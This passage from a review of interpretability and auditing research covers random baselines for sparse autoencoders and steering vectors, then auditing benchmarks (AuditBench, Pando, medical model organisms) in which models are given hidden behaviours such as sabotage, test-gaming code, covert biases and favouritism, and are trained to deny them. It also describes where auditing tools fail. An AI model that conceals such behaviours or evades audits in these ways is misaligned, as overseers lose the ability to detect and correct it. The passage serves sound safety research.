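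The 7% to 9% figure understates how much the SAEs captured, because they mostly found the most common features. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of the variance. The most common 43% supply almost 99%, yet TopK's explained variance was no higher than that of the other designs. So explained variance did not distinguish an SAE that had found the features behind about half of the variance from one that had found the features behind nearly all of it. Rare features also matter more for safety than their share of the variance suggests, because someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour is often looking for something rare.

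The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real concepts. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features. With 20 active features, its average best similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three designs.

### SAEs with random parts

Because nobody knows a real model's true features, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real models by comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE's encoder directions determine which texts activate each feature, and its decoder directions determine what each feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the activation. The frozen-decoder variant keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values while the encoder learns. The frozen-encoder variant keeps the encoder directions random and trains only the decoder and the activation thresholds. The soft-frozen decoder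 can learn a little, but each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing rows give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five features to recognise a property of a text, such as its language or topic. For the editing test, researchers replace some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

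| Measure | No skill | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | about 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also measured interpretability by having one language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

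### What "match" means here

According to the abstract, the partly random SAEs "match" the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these figures come from different variants, and no single variant matched the trained SAE on all three. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing.

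The paper's appendix compares trained SAEs with partly random ones 30 times on each measure, using two SAE designs, three layers across two models, and five random versions. The trained SAE's lead was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on single-feature probing, and 20 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two perform equally, because each average comes from only three training runs and Korznikov and colleagues did not say beforehand how small a gap would count as a match.

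The editing scores are also easy to misread, because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. It never changes the intended fact but always preserves the others. The frozen decoder in the table keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over that level. On a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, the random versions scored close to the trained SAEs, but even the trained SAEs scored just 0.51 to 0.53, barely above the score for doing nothing.

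More fundamentally, each variant removes only part of what an SAE learns. Interpretability and probing depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder variants still train the encoder. The soft-frozen SAE's interpretable features are therefore not random in when they activate, which is what this test measures. The frozen encoder is the better control here, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. Its standard version was also significantly worse than the trained SAE at single-feature probing in five of the six combinations of design, model and layer.

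Its strong performance is still informative. With tens of thousands of random features to choose from, some will happen to correlate with almost any concept. A good probing score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned that concept.

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest variant at editing, and the trained SAE never significantly outperformed it there. Its similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees from its starting position. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that directions limited in this way have a negligible chance of including any given true feature direction. But a direction can be useful without reaching the true feature, because one that starts perpendicular to the feature can end with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it.

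Their own results suggest that the soft-frozen SAE may do well because of the small amount it learns. With a fully frozen decoder and the same kind of random start, the editing score was 0.56. Letting the decoder's directions turn by up to 18 degrees raised it to 0.68, three quarters of the way to the trained SAE's 0.72.

The results support the claim that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found a model's real features, which is narrower than "match" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues also summarise their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train all three variants and report the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail.

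### The model's own neurons as a baseline

Partly random SAEs show whether training an SAE adds anything, but not whether researchers need a second network at all. In autumn 2026, several groups argued that researchers often don't need one. The usual argument for SAEs is superposition, the idea that a model packs more concepts into a layer than it has neurons, so each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for this. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the model's design made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. The essay presents its wider argument as a working hypothesis.

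Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. In November, as part of an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about who wrote a Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The texts that activate this neuron cover two unrelated subjects, but its contribution is the same in both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

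Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Without training on labelled examples, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

The case for neurons is not settled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, argues that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity figures come from one model. In that model, keeping the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts tested raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same error limit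 to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each neuron is readable, a single prediction may involve too many of them for a person to follow.

The neuron work suggests adding a fourth comparison, the model's own neurons, to tests like Korznikov and colleagues'. They compared SAEs only with other SAEs, so a design could beat all three of their variants and still be no better than neurons, which need no extra training. Claims about neurons need random controls too, since random encoder directions also produced some features that were easy to describe.

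### Random directions in steering

In steering research, the usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the steering vector changes the model's behaviour more, researchers often conclude that the change comes from the concept the vector represents. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a safety assessment in which Anthropic used random controls. Anthropic reports that suppressing one vector linked to a model's awareness of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random controls had much smaller effects.

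A small replication in the discussion of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* compared the real steering vector with a random one. The real vector lowered a model's agreeableness score from 77 to 62, while the score with the random vector was 78. The real vector also raised the power-seeking score from 19 to 33, but the random vector raised it too, to 24. One random vector isn't enough to tell whether a five-point rise is typical, so the comparison needs many of them.

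It also needs a fair way to set their strength. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, argue that equal length is the wrong standard, because a model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. If it barely responds to a random direction, the real vector can win simply by disturbing the model more. Luo and colleagues therefore match vectors on their side effects. They run the model on unrelated prompts and measure how far steering shifts its next-word probabilities, using a standard measure called KL divergence. For small changes,

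side effect ≈ ½ c² S

where c is the strength of steering and S is the model's sensitivity in that direction. If the model is four times as sensitive to one direction as to another, that direction gets half the strength. Luo and colleagues set every strength using only the unrelated prompts, so they couldn't tune it to improve the result. The comparison then shows which vector changes the target behaviour most for a given amount of disturbance elsewhere, though the match holds only for prompts like the ones they used.

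They applied this method to a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They built it in the usual way, by averaging differences in activations, here between paired texts that show the desired behaviour and its opposite. On 128 test items, the vector moved the model's preference towards the desired answer by an average of 4.23 on the scale of its raw output scores. Luo and colleagues compared this with 320 random directions from each of three families:

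- Isotropic directions can point anywhere in the space of activations.
- PCA directions are random combinations of the eight directions in which the activations vary most.
- Sign-shuffled directions come from the same pairs as the real vector, but a coin toss decides which text in each pair counts as the desired one.

| Family | Effect that 95% of draws stay below | Draws at least as strong as the real vector | Corrected p-value | Draws with cosine of 0.5 or more to the real vector |
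|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the average effect beat the isotropic and PCA directions but narrowly failed against the sign-shuffled ones. If k draws are at least as strong as the real vector, the p-value before correction is (k + 1)/321. With no such draws in the other two families, the vector would have passed if two sign-shuffled draws, instead of four, had been at least as strong.

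### An easy control and a leaky one

Isotropic directions are easy to beat because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. In d dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 for this cosine, so almost all of their isotropic draws were nearly perpendicular to the real vector. Even so, these draws produced 26.5% of its effect on average.

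Random directions that were partly similar to the real vector had far larger effects. When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 random directions and grouped them by cosine similarity to the real vector, the average effects were as follows.

| Average cosine to the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
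| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 gets nearly three quarters of the effect and would comfortably beat most isotropic draws. Beating random directions therefore shows that a vector is better than an unrelated one, but not that researchers have found the model's direction for honesty or any other concept, because many different vectors could pass the same test. The pattern comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the three families differ in more than their cosines, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

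Sign-shuffled directions have the opposite weakness, since they can retain much of the real vector. Suppose the difference between the two texts is exactly the same in every pair. Flipping some of the signs and averaging gives a shorter or reversed copy of that difference, and once researchers adjust its strength, the "random" direction is the real vector pointing forwards or backwards. Real pairs don't agree so perfectly, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is approximately

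A = (typical part of a pair's difference along the real vector) / (typical length of a pair's difference)

where "typical" means the root mean square over all pairs. The number of pairs cancels out of this formula, so adding more of them doesn't solve the problem. For the Qwen vector, A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, although all the models came from two related Qwen series.

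The real vector narrowly failed this control because the four sign-shuffled directions that beat it were close copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The copies get closer as the concept appears more consistently across the pairs, so this control is hardest to beat when the real direction is clearest.

Luo and colleagues don't think this overturns the result. The p-value remains valid if, apart from the concept under test, either text in a pair could equally well have been the positive one, but the similarity affects what the test can detect. They recommend publishing A and the cosines beside the p-value, which requires no further model runs.

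### Positive controls and failed tests

Researchers use a positive control, a case in which they already expect a clear effect, to check that a vector can pass the test at all. If no vector could pass, a failure would not be evidence against any particular vector. Luo and colleagues used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while a vector for less toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. All three of these results failed a further check that allowed for slight violations of the assumption that the texts are interchangeable.

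Besides comparing averages, the complete test requires a vector to beat random directions on the items where it does worst, so a vector that harms a few cases can't pass on a good average alone. The anti-sycophancy vector failed this requirement against all three families. On at least seven of the 128 items, it moved the model away from the desired answer by 1.5 or more.

The French vector shows that a vector can pass such a test, but not that the anti-sycophancy test was sensitive enough, because the two tests differed. The positive controls used 512 items instead of 128, 999 random directions per family instead of 320, and a different way of shuffling the signs. To measure sensitivity more directly, Luo and colleagues built artificial vectors containing a known amount of the direction that most increases the desired behaviour. Under a simpler pass rule with 100 draws per family, they detected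 vectors with a cosine of 0.20 to that direction but missed those with 0.15. The real vector's cosine was 0.154, so the test can't rule out that it works.

Luo and colleagues say that a "non-pass" does not mean a vector is equivalent to random directions. The anti-sycophancy vector clearly does something specific, since subtracting it moved the model's preference by −3.90, almost as far as adding it moved the preference the other way. But the evidence is too weak to show that its effect exceeds that of sign-shuffled directions.

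Random directions also can't show whether a vector changes the intended behaviour or a similar one. A model that contradicts everyone will look less sycophantic whenever the user is wrong. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods each. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score of the correct answer in all four combinations. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of them, which suggests that the vectors made the models more contrary rather than more truthful. The exception was Qwen with one scoring method, and even with that method the number of facts it got right when the user was wrong fell from 51 to 50.

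The results changed again when the models wrote their own answers and three people rated them. Steering led DeepSeek to state the correct fact to a mistaken user in 11 more of the 64 cases, with no sign of harm when the user was right. It led Qwen, which had done better on the scores, to do so in one more case.

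## Auditing tools against plain questioning

SAEs and steering vectors can also help someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model. Anthropic carried out an alignment audit of Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the audit as a systematic investigation of the model's tendencies, including sycophancy and hidden goals. An auditor can always just talk to the model, so plain questioning is the baseline. A white-box tool, which reads or changes the model's internals, should reveal something that questioning doesn't.

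Researchers can't easily score an audit of an ordinary model because nobody has a list of its hidden faults. So they train a model to have a known behaviour, and often to deny having it, then check whether an auditor finds the behaviour. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

### The AuditBench models and their investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, show up only when the conversation turns to a relevant topic.

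The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chat transcripts that show it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Direct questions revealed the behaviour in many of the resulting models, so the researchers also trained the models not to reveal it. The weaker of two methods trained only on answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of training against disclosure produced 56 models.

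The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write about 25,000 tokens, not counting what its tools returned, and then had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model in each of 13 tool settings.

In the default setting the agent could only chat with the model and add to its standing instructions. The other 12 settings each added one tool. Seven of these were black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The simplest three give the agent new ways to get text from the model:

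- Prefilling writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model finish it.
- Text completion makes the model continue raw text, outside the chat format.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message.

Each of these tools also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. The remaining black-box tool let the agent read conversations that Petri, an automatic auditing program, had held with the target.

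| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the 13 settings tests an agent that guesses without questioning the model, so we don't know how well guessing alone would do. It would score above zero, because a fixed list that included flattery and deference to users would be right about 2 of the 14 behaviours, or 14%. Wrong guesses also aren't penalised, because every model in the benchmark has something to find, but an auditor of real models needs to know how often a tool raises a false alarm. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include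 harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. That is encouraging, but two benign models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

### Where the tools helped

AuditBench tested five white-box tools. One listed active SAE features, and two added steering vectors. The other two were the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer's activations already make likely, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. The table shows the average effect of all five compared with chat alone.

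| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These four changes average roughly zero. If Sheshadri and colleagues had reported only an overall figure, white-box tools would have looked useless, even though they raised the success rate by a sixth in one group. Results also varied between tools within that group. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat there, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%.

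Anthropic says in its summary that white-box tools help "primarily on easier targets". The evidence that they do harm on harder targets is weaker, because each group has only 14 models and a gap of 3 or 4 points could be noise. The gain on easier targets may also be somewhat inflated, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training against confession, and included those models in the results.

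The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, had even more uneven results. It found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on transcripts. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce some of them when asked to continue raw text. The 58.0% average could therefore be a poor predictor of the tool's success on a model that acquired a bad behaviour some other way and has no such documents to reproduce. On the hardest group, transcript-trained models with the stronger training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and the best was only 2.1 points ahead.

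Results for single behaviours vary even more. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this favouritism. With scaffolded user sampling, the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

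Giving the agent Petri's transcripts lowered its overall success rate, but the effect varied by type of model. Success rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for models that defer to users who are wrong, and fell from 60 to 37 for models that withhold information to protect animals. An auditor with enough time therefore has a reason to run the agent both with and without the transcripts.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

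Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a stronger model that already knew the behaviour judged how much of the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on such tests but still didn't help the agent, which the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

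Part of the gap comes from agents not using the tool. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had plain text completion, it never called the tool. The agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models. Agents also wasted prefilling by starting the model's reply with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

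Other tools hurt auditing by distracting the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

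An agent can also have the right evidence and fail to interpret it correctly. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about coding and puzzles. Other models grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

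The last problem suggests that one of the standalone tests overstates how much a tool helps an auditor. The judge in that test already knows the answer and only has to recognise evidence for it, while an auditor has to work out the answer. A tool's score on the test is therefore closer to an upper limit on its usefulness than to a prediction of it.

### Whether the comparison is even

The three winning tools in AuditBench differ from the white-box tools in more than access, so their success doesn't show that a model's outputs reveal more than its internals. A single call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 replies to 100 different prompts, and the tokens used to write those prompts don't count towards the agent's 25,000. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools always return results for the same 50 general prompts. If the agent suspects a bias about regulation, it can't request SAE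 features for a question on that topic.

The plain versions of the winning tools had the same access to the model and did no better than chat. Most of the gain therefore came from the automatic prompt writing, at least for an agent as weak as Haiku 4.5, which made poor use of the plain tools. The researchers also improved the white-box tools by using a language model to filter out incoherent SAE output and tuning the filters, but these tools had nothing comparable to 100 fresh prompts on a chosen theme.

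Two further settings would separate the effects. In one, the second model would write 100 ordinary chat messages, which would show how much of the gain comes from asking more questions. In the other, it would write 100 prompts and the agent would get the SAE features for each. The current ranking is useful for choosing among these 13 settings, but it doesn't show whether the internals contain less information about the hidden behaviour.

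### Controlling what the model explains

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) identify a different problem with such comparisons. If an auditor could learn the hidden behaviour by asking the model, a white-box tool may appear to help only because it led the auditor to ask. They call this the elicitation confounder and build a benchmark to remove it.

The researchers trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a known rule. The inputs have ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition, and the rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A simple rule might give yes for every used car and no for every new one. One third of the models learned only the answers. Another third also learned to give the true reason ("yes, because…"). The rest learned to give the answer with a false reason, taken from a second rule that uses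 entirely different fields.

Every auditor sees the same ten inputs with the planted model's answers, and may also get one tool's output on those inputs. It can't ask anything else. One language model writes down the rule it infers, and another uses that rule to predict the answers to 90 new inputs. The score is how often those predictions match the planted model's answers.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

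0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. The proof starts from the best predictor, which answers yes whenever it assigns yes a higher probability than no. If it assigns yes a probability of η, it is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. The tool can raise accuracy only by shifting η, so the gain is at most the average size of the shift. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that average in terms of I.

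If the examples and the explanation reveal everything that the tool does, I is zero and so is the gain. Otherwise the bound is loose, because a gain of 5 points requires only 0.005 units of information, less than 1% of what a yes-or-no answer can carry. The lower limit of zero applies only to an ideal auditor, who can ignore a useless tool. AuditBench's agents couldn't, and they did 13 points worse with honesty steering.

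### What each tool added

The table shows the average accuracy in each condition, with 90% intervals of about 2 points either side. "Gradients" measure how much small changes in each field affect the model's preference for yes over no, and RelP refines the same idea. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another and the answer.

| What the auditor gets | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
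|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Examples only, searched by a program | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

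When the model explains itself truthfully, asking it beats every white-box tool. When it gives no explanation or a misleading one, the two gradient methods improve on the examples alone by roughly 3 to 5 points. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing are never more than half a point better than the examples alone.

The choice of baseline matters most in the truthful column, where RelP gains 6.4 points over the examples alone, its largest gain in any condition. A paper that used only that baseline would report this as RelP's best result without showing that an auditor could have done better by asking the model why. Averaging the three columns would hide that the model's explanation is the best source in one condition and the worst in another.

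The last row is a reason for caution about the 3 to 5 points gained from gradients. The program samples 200,000 possible decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. It doesn't use the model's internals or its explanations. With misleading explanations, it comes within 0.2 points of RelP and scores higher than plain gradients. With no explanation, RelP leads the program by 2.6 points, compared with 4.7 over the language model that had only the examples. So that language model wasn't making full use of its ten examples, and some of the apparent gain from gradients might disappear if the same evidence were interpreted better. The program does have an unfair advantage, because it is designed around the fact that the answer is a small decision tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

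RelP is more clearly useful for finding which fields matter. Without explanations, it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%, while the tree-search program reached 68.0%. Accuracy rose less because the auditor must also find the exact thresholds, such as the price above which the model's answer is no. RelP's lead over examples alone was about 6 points for rules with two or three fields. It was 2 points for one field, where ten examples are nearly enough, and under 4 for four fields, where every method does badly. With only three examples, its lead grew to about 10 points.

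Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. For the car models, they measured how much of the variation in a tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule. The share was 56% for RelP, 19% for gradients and at most about 2% for the logit lens and several ways of choosing SAE features. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended only on which field was being scored. For one car model that decided by condition alone, the SAE tool returned features for the BMW brand and vehicle safety, which are related to cars but irrelevant to the decision.

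One reason may be that the SAEs were trained before the rule was planted. An SAE fitted to the original Gemma has features for cars, but it could not have learned one for a rule added later. AuditBench's SAE was also fitted to the original Llama. Both negative results therefore concern ready-made SAEs, which most auditors would have, and one trained on the altered model might do better.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail on such a simple task are unlikely to succeed on a real audit. That is plausible for tools that had every advantage, but the task's simplicity also favours gradients. The ten named fields give the auditor a complete list of candidates, so gradients are only needed to rank them, whereas the agent in AuditBench had to come up with the candidates itself.

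### How researchers make the planted models

These results all depend on planted models behaving like models with real faults. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from Arcadia Alignment, argues that the field needs more natural planted models, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how the planted model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues found such a problem in their own benchmark. In the data for the stronger training against confession, about 11% of the examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so the models learned to invent replies from the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken the error's effects for those of the stronger training.

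Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted three biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. They trained only the models' choice of answer, so they did not directly control the written reasoning. An auditing agent then investigated 163 models that had reliably learned a bias, and a language model scored its conclusions from 1 to 5.

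The models differed greatly in how openly they stated the bias. When they gave the biased answer, their reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. Using questions alone, the auditor found the race bias most easily, then gender, then age. Across models, the correlation between openness and audit success was 0.79.

We would expect this correlation if auditors mostly find what models write down, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it appears to pool the three biases. Three groups of these sizes that differed cleanly on both measures would give a correlation of about 0.88 even if openness made no difference within any group. The result therefore depends largely on comparing three biases, which also differ in other ways. Separate correlations for each bias would be more convincing.

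The three white-box tools that Wang and colleagues tested helped most in auditing the race bias, where they were least needed because the models usually stated that bias themselves. All three improved that audit, but honesty steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21. In one case, a steered model claimed that a patient was taking lithium when the question mentioned a different drug. The auditor spent an entire run on a supposed lithium bias and never tested age, and the score fell from 3.11 to 1.

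The questioning baseline could also have been stronger. The auditor with no white-box tools used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns. It asked more about the age bias than about the others and still did worst on it. Extra turns alone might therefore not have helped, but a more persistent auditor would be a fairer baseline.

Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that does less damage to a model's other abilities. The released versions had kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality. A judge could tell their written reasoning on maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. After retraining, this fell to between 53% and 58%. The logit lens tended to improve most on models whose general abilities recovered most, so damage to the models may explain some of its failure in Pando, although this evidence is only a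 correlation. Single audits were also noisy. On one model with a three-field rule, the same RelP auditor scored between 47% and 87% over five runs.

The paper's broader claim, that a model's general quality predicts how well an audit will go, has less support. Wang and colleagues calculated 60 correlations between quality measures and the auditor's score on the medical models. Only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was negative, meaning that gender-biased models with better chat skills were harder to audit.

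The medical study and AuditBench both found white-box tools most useful on models that were already easy to question. In Pando, gradients were most useful relative to questioning when the model's explanations were missing or false. These findings may not conflict, because neither AuditBench nor the medical study gave its auditor a tool that ranks parts of the input by their influence on a particular answer. An auditor could use such a tool to check whether a suspected factor, such as a patient's age, changed the recommended treatment. But the auditor could also change the age in the question and ask again, which needs no access to the model's internals, and the tool would have to beat that baseline.

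## Why unfavourable comparisons go missing

We know about the failures described so far because someone ran the comparison and published the result. Other mechanisms may fail in the same way, but their developers may never have run the comparison, may have used a weak baseline, or may have left an unfavourable result out of the paper. In each case readers see a mechanism that appears to work, so most of the evidence about why unfavourable comparisons go missing is indirect, and much of it comes from other sciences.

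### Rewards for positive results

*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, gives four reasons why AI researchers seldom publish negative results. Journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, other researchers rarely cite them, and funders prefer favourable outcomes. The paper takes these reasons from articles about other sciences and doesn't measure how much each one matters in AI.

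A clearer measurement comes from psychology, where some journals accept "Registered Reports", studies they promise to publish whatever the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose this format for claims they already doubt, which could explain part of the 52-point gap, but probably not all of it.

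Much of the unfavourable evidence goes missing before anyone submits it to a journal. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues of experiments run through TESS, a programme that carries out survey experiments for social scientists. The programme kept a list of its experiments, so Franco and colleagues could also trace those that never became papers. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published.

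*The positivity trap* (Winthrop, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey of more than 11,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature. In the survey, 53% had obtained null results, which included negative and inconclusive ones. Of those researchers, 68% had shared such results in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. Among those who submitted a paper based mostly on null results, 58% said the journal accepted it and 37% said it didn't.

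In a publisher's survey, about 70 of every 100 researchers with null results never submitted any, while journals rejected submissions from about 11. Expecting rejection seems to keep more null results unpublished than rejection itself, and 82% of respondents thought null results make acceptance less likely. The survey counts researchers instead of results and covers all sciences, and the publisher would gain from more submissions.

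A separate cause is the lack of an obvious place to publish, though it is probably a weaker one in AI safety. Only 15% of the respondents knew of a journal that encourages null results. Of those who valued null results but had never tried to share their own, 52% didn't know where to send them. But AI safety researchers can put a preprint or a post online without a journal's approval, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with its disappointing SAE results. A post may do less for a career than a conference paper, though, so weak rewards may still discourage researchers from sharing such results.

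Chauhan also estimates a "null result gap" for three fields:

gap = share of published claims presented as successful − share that hold up when repeated

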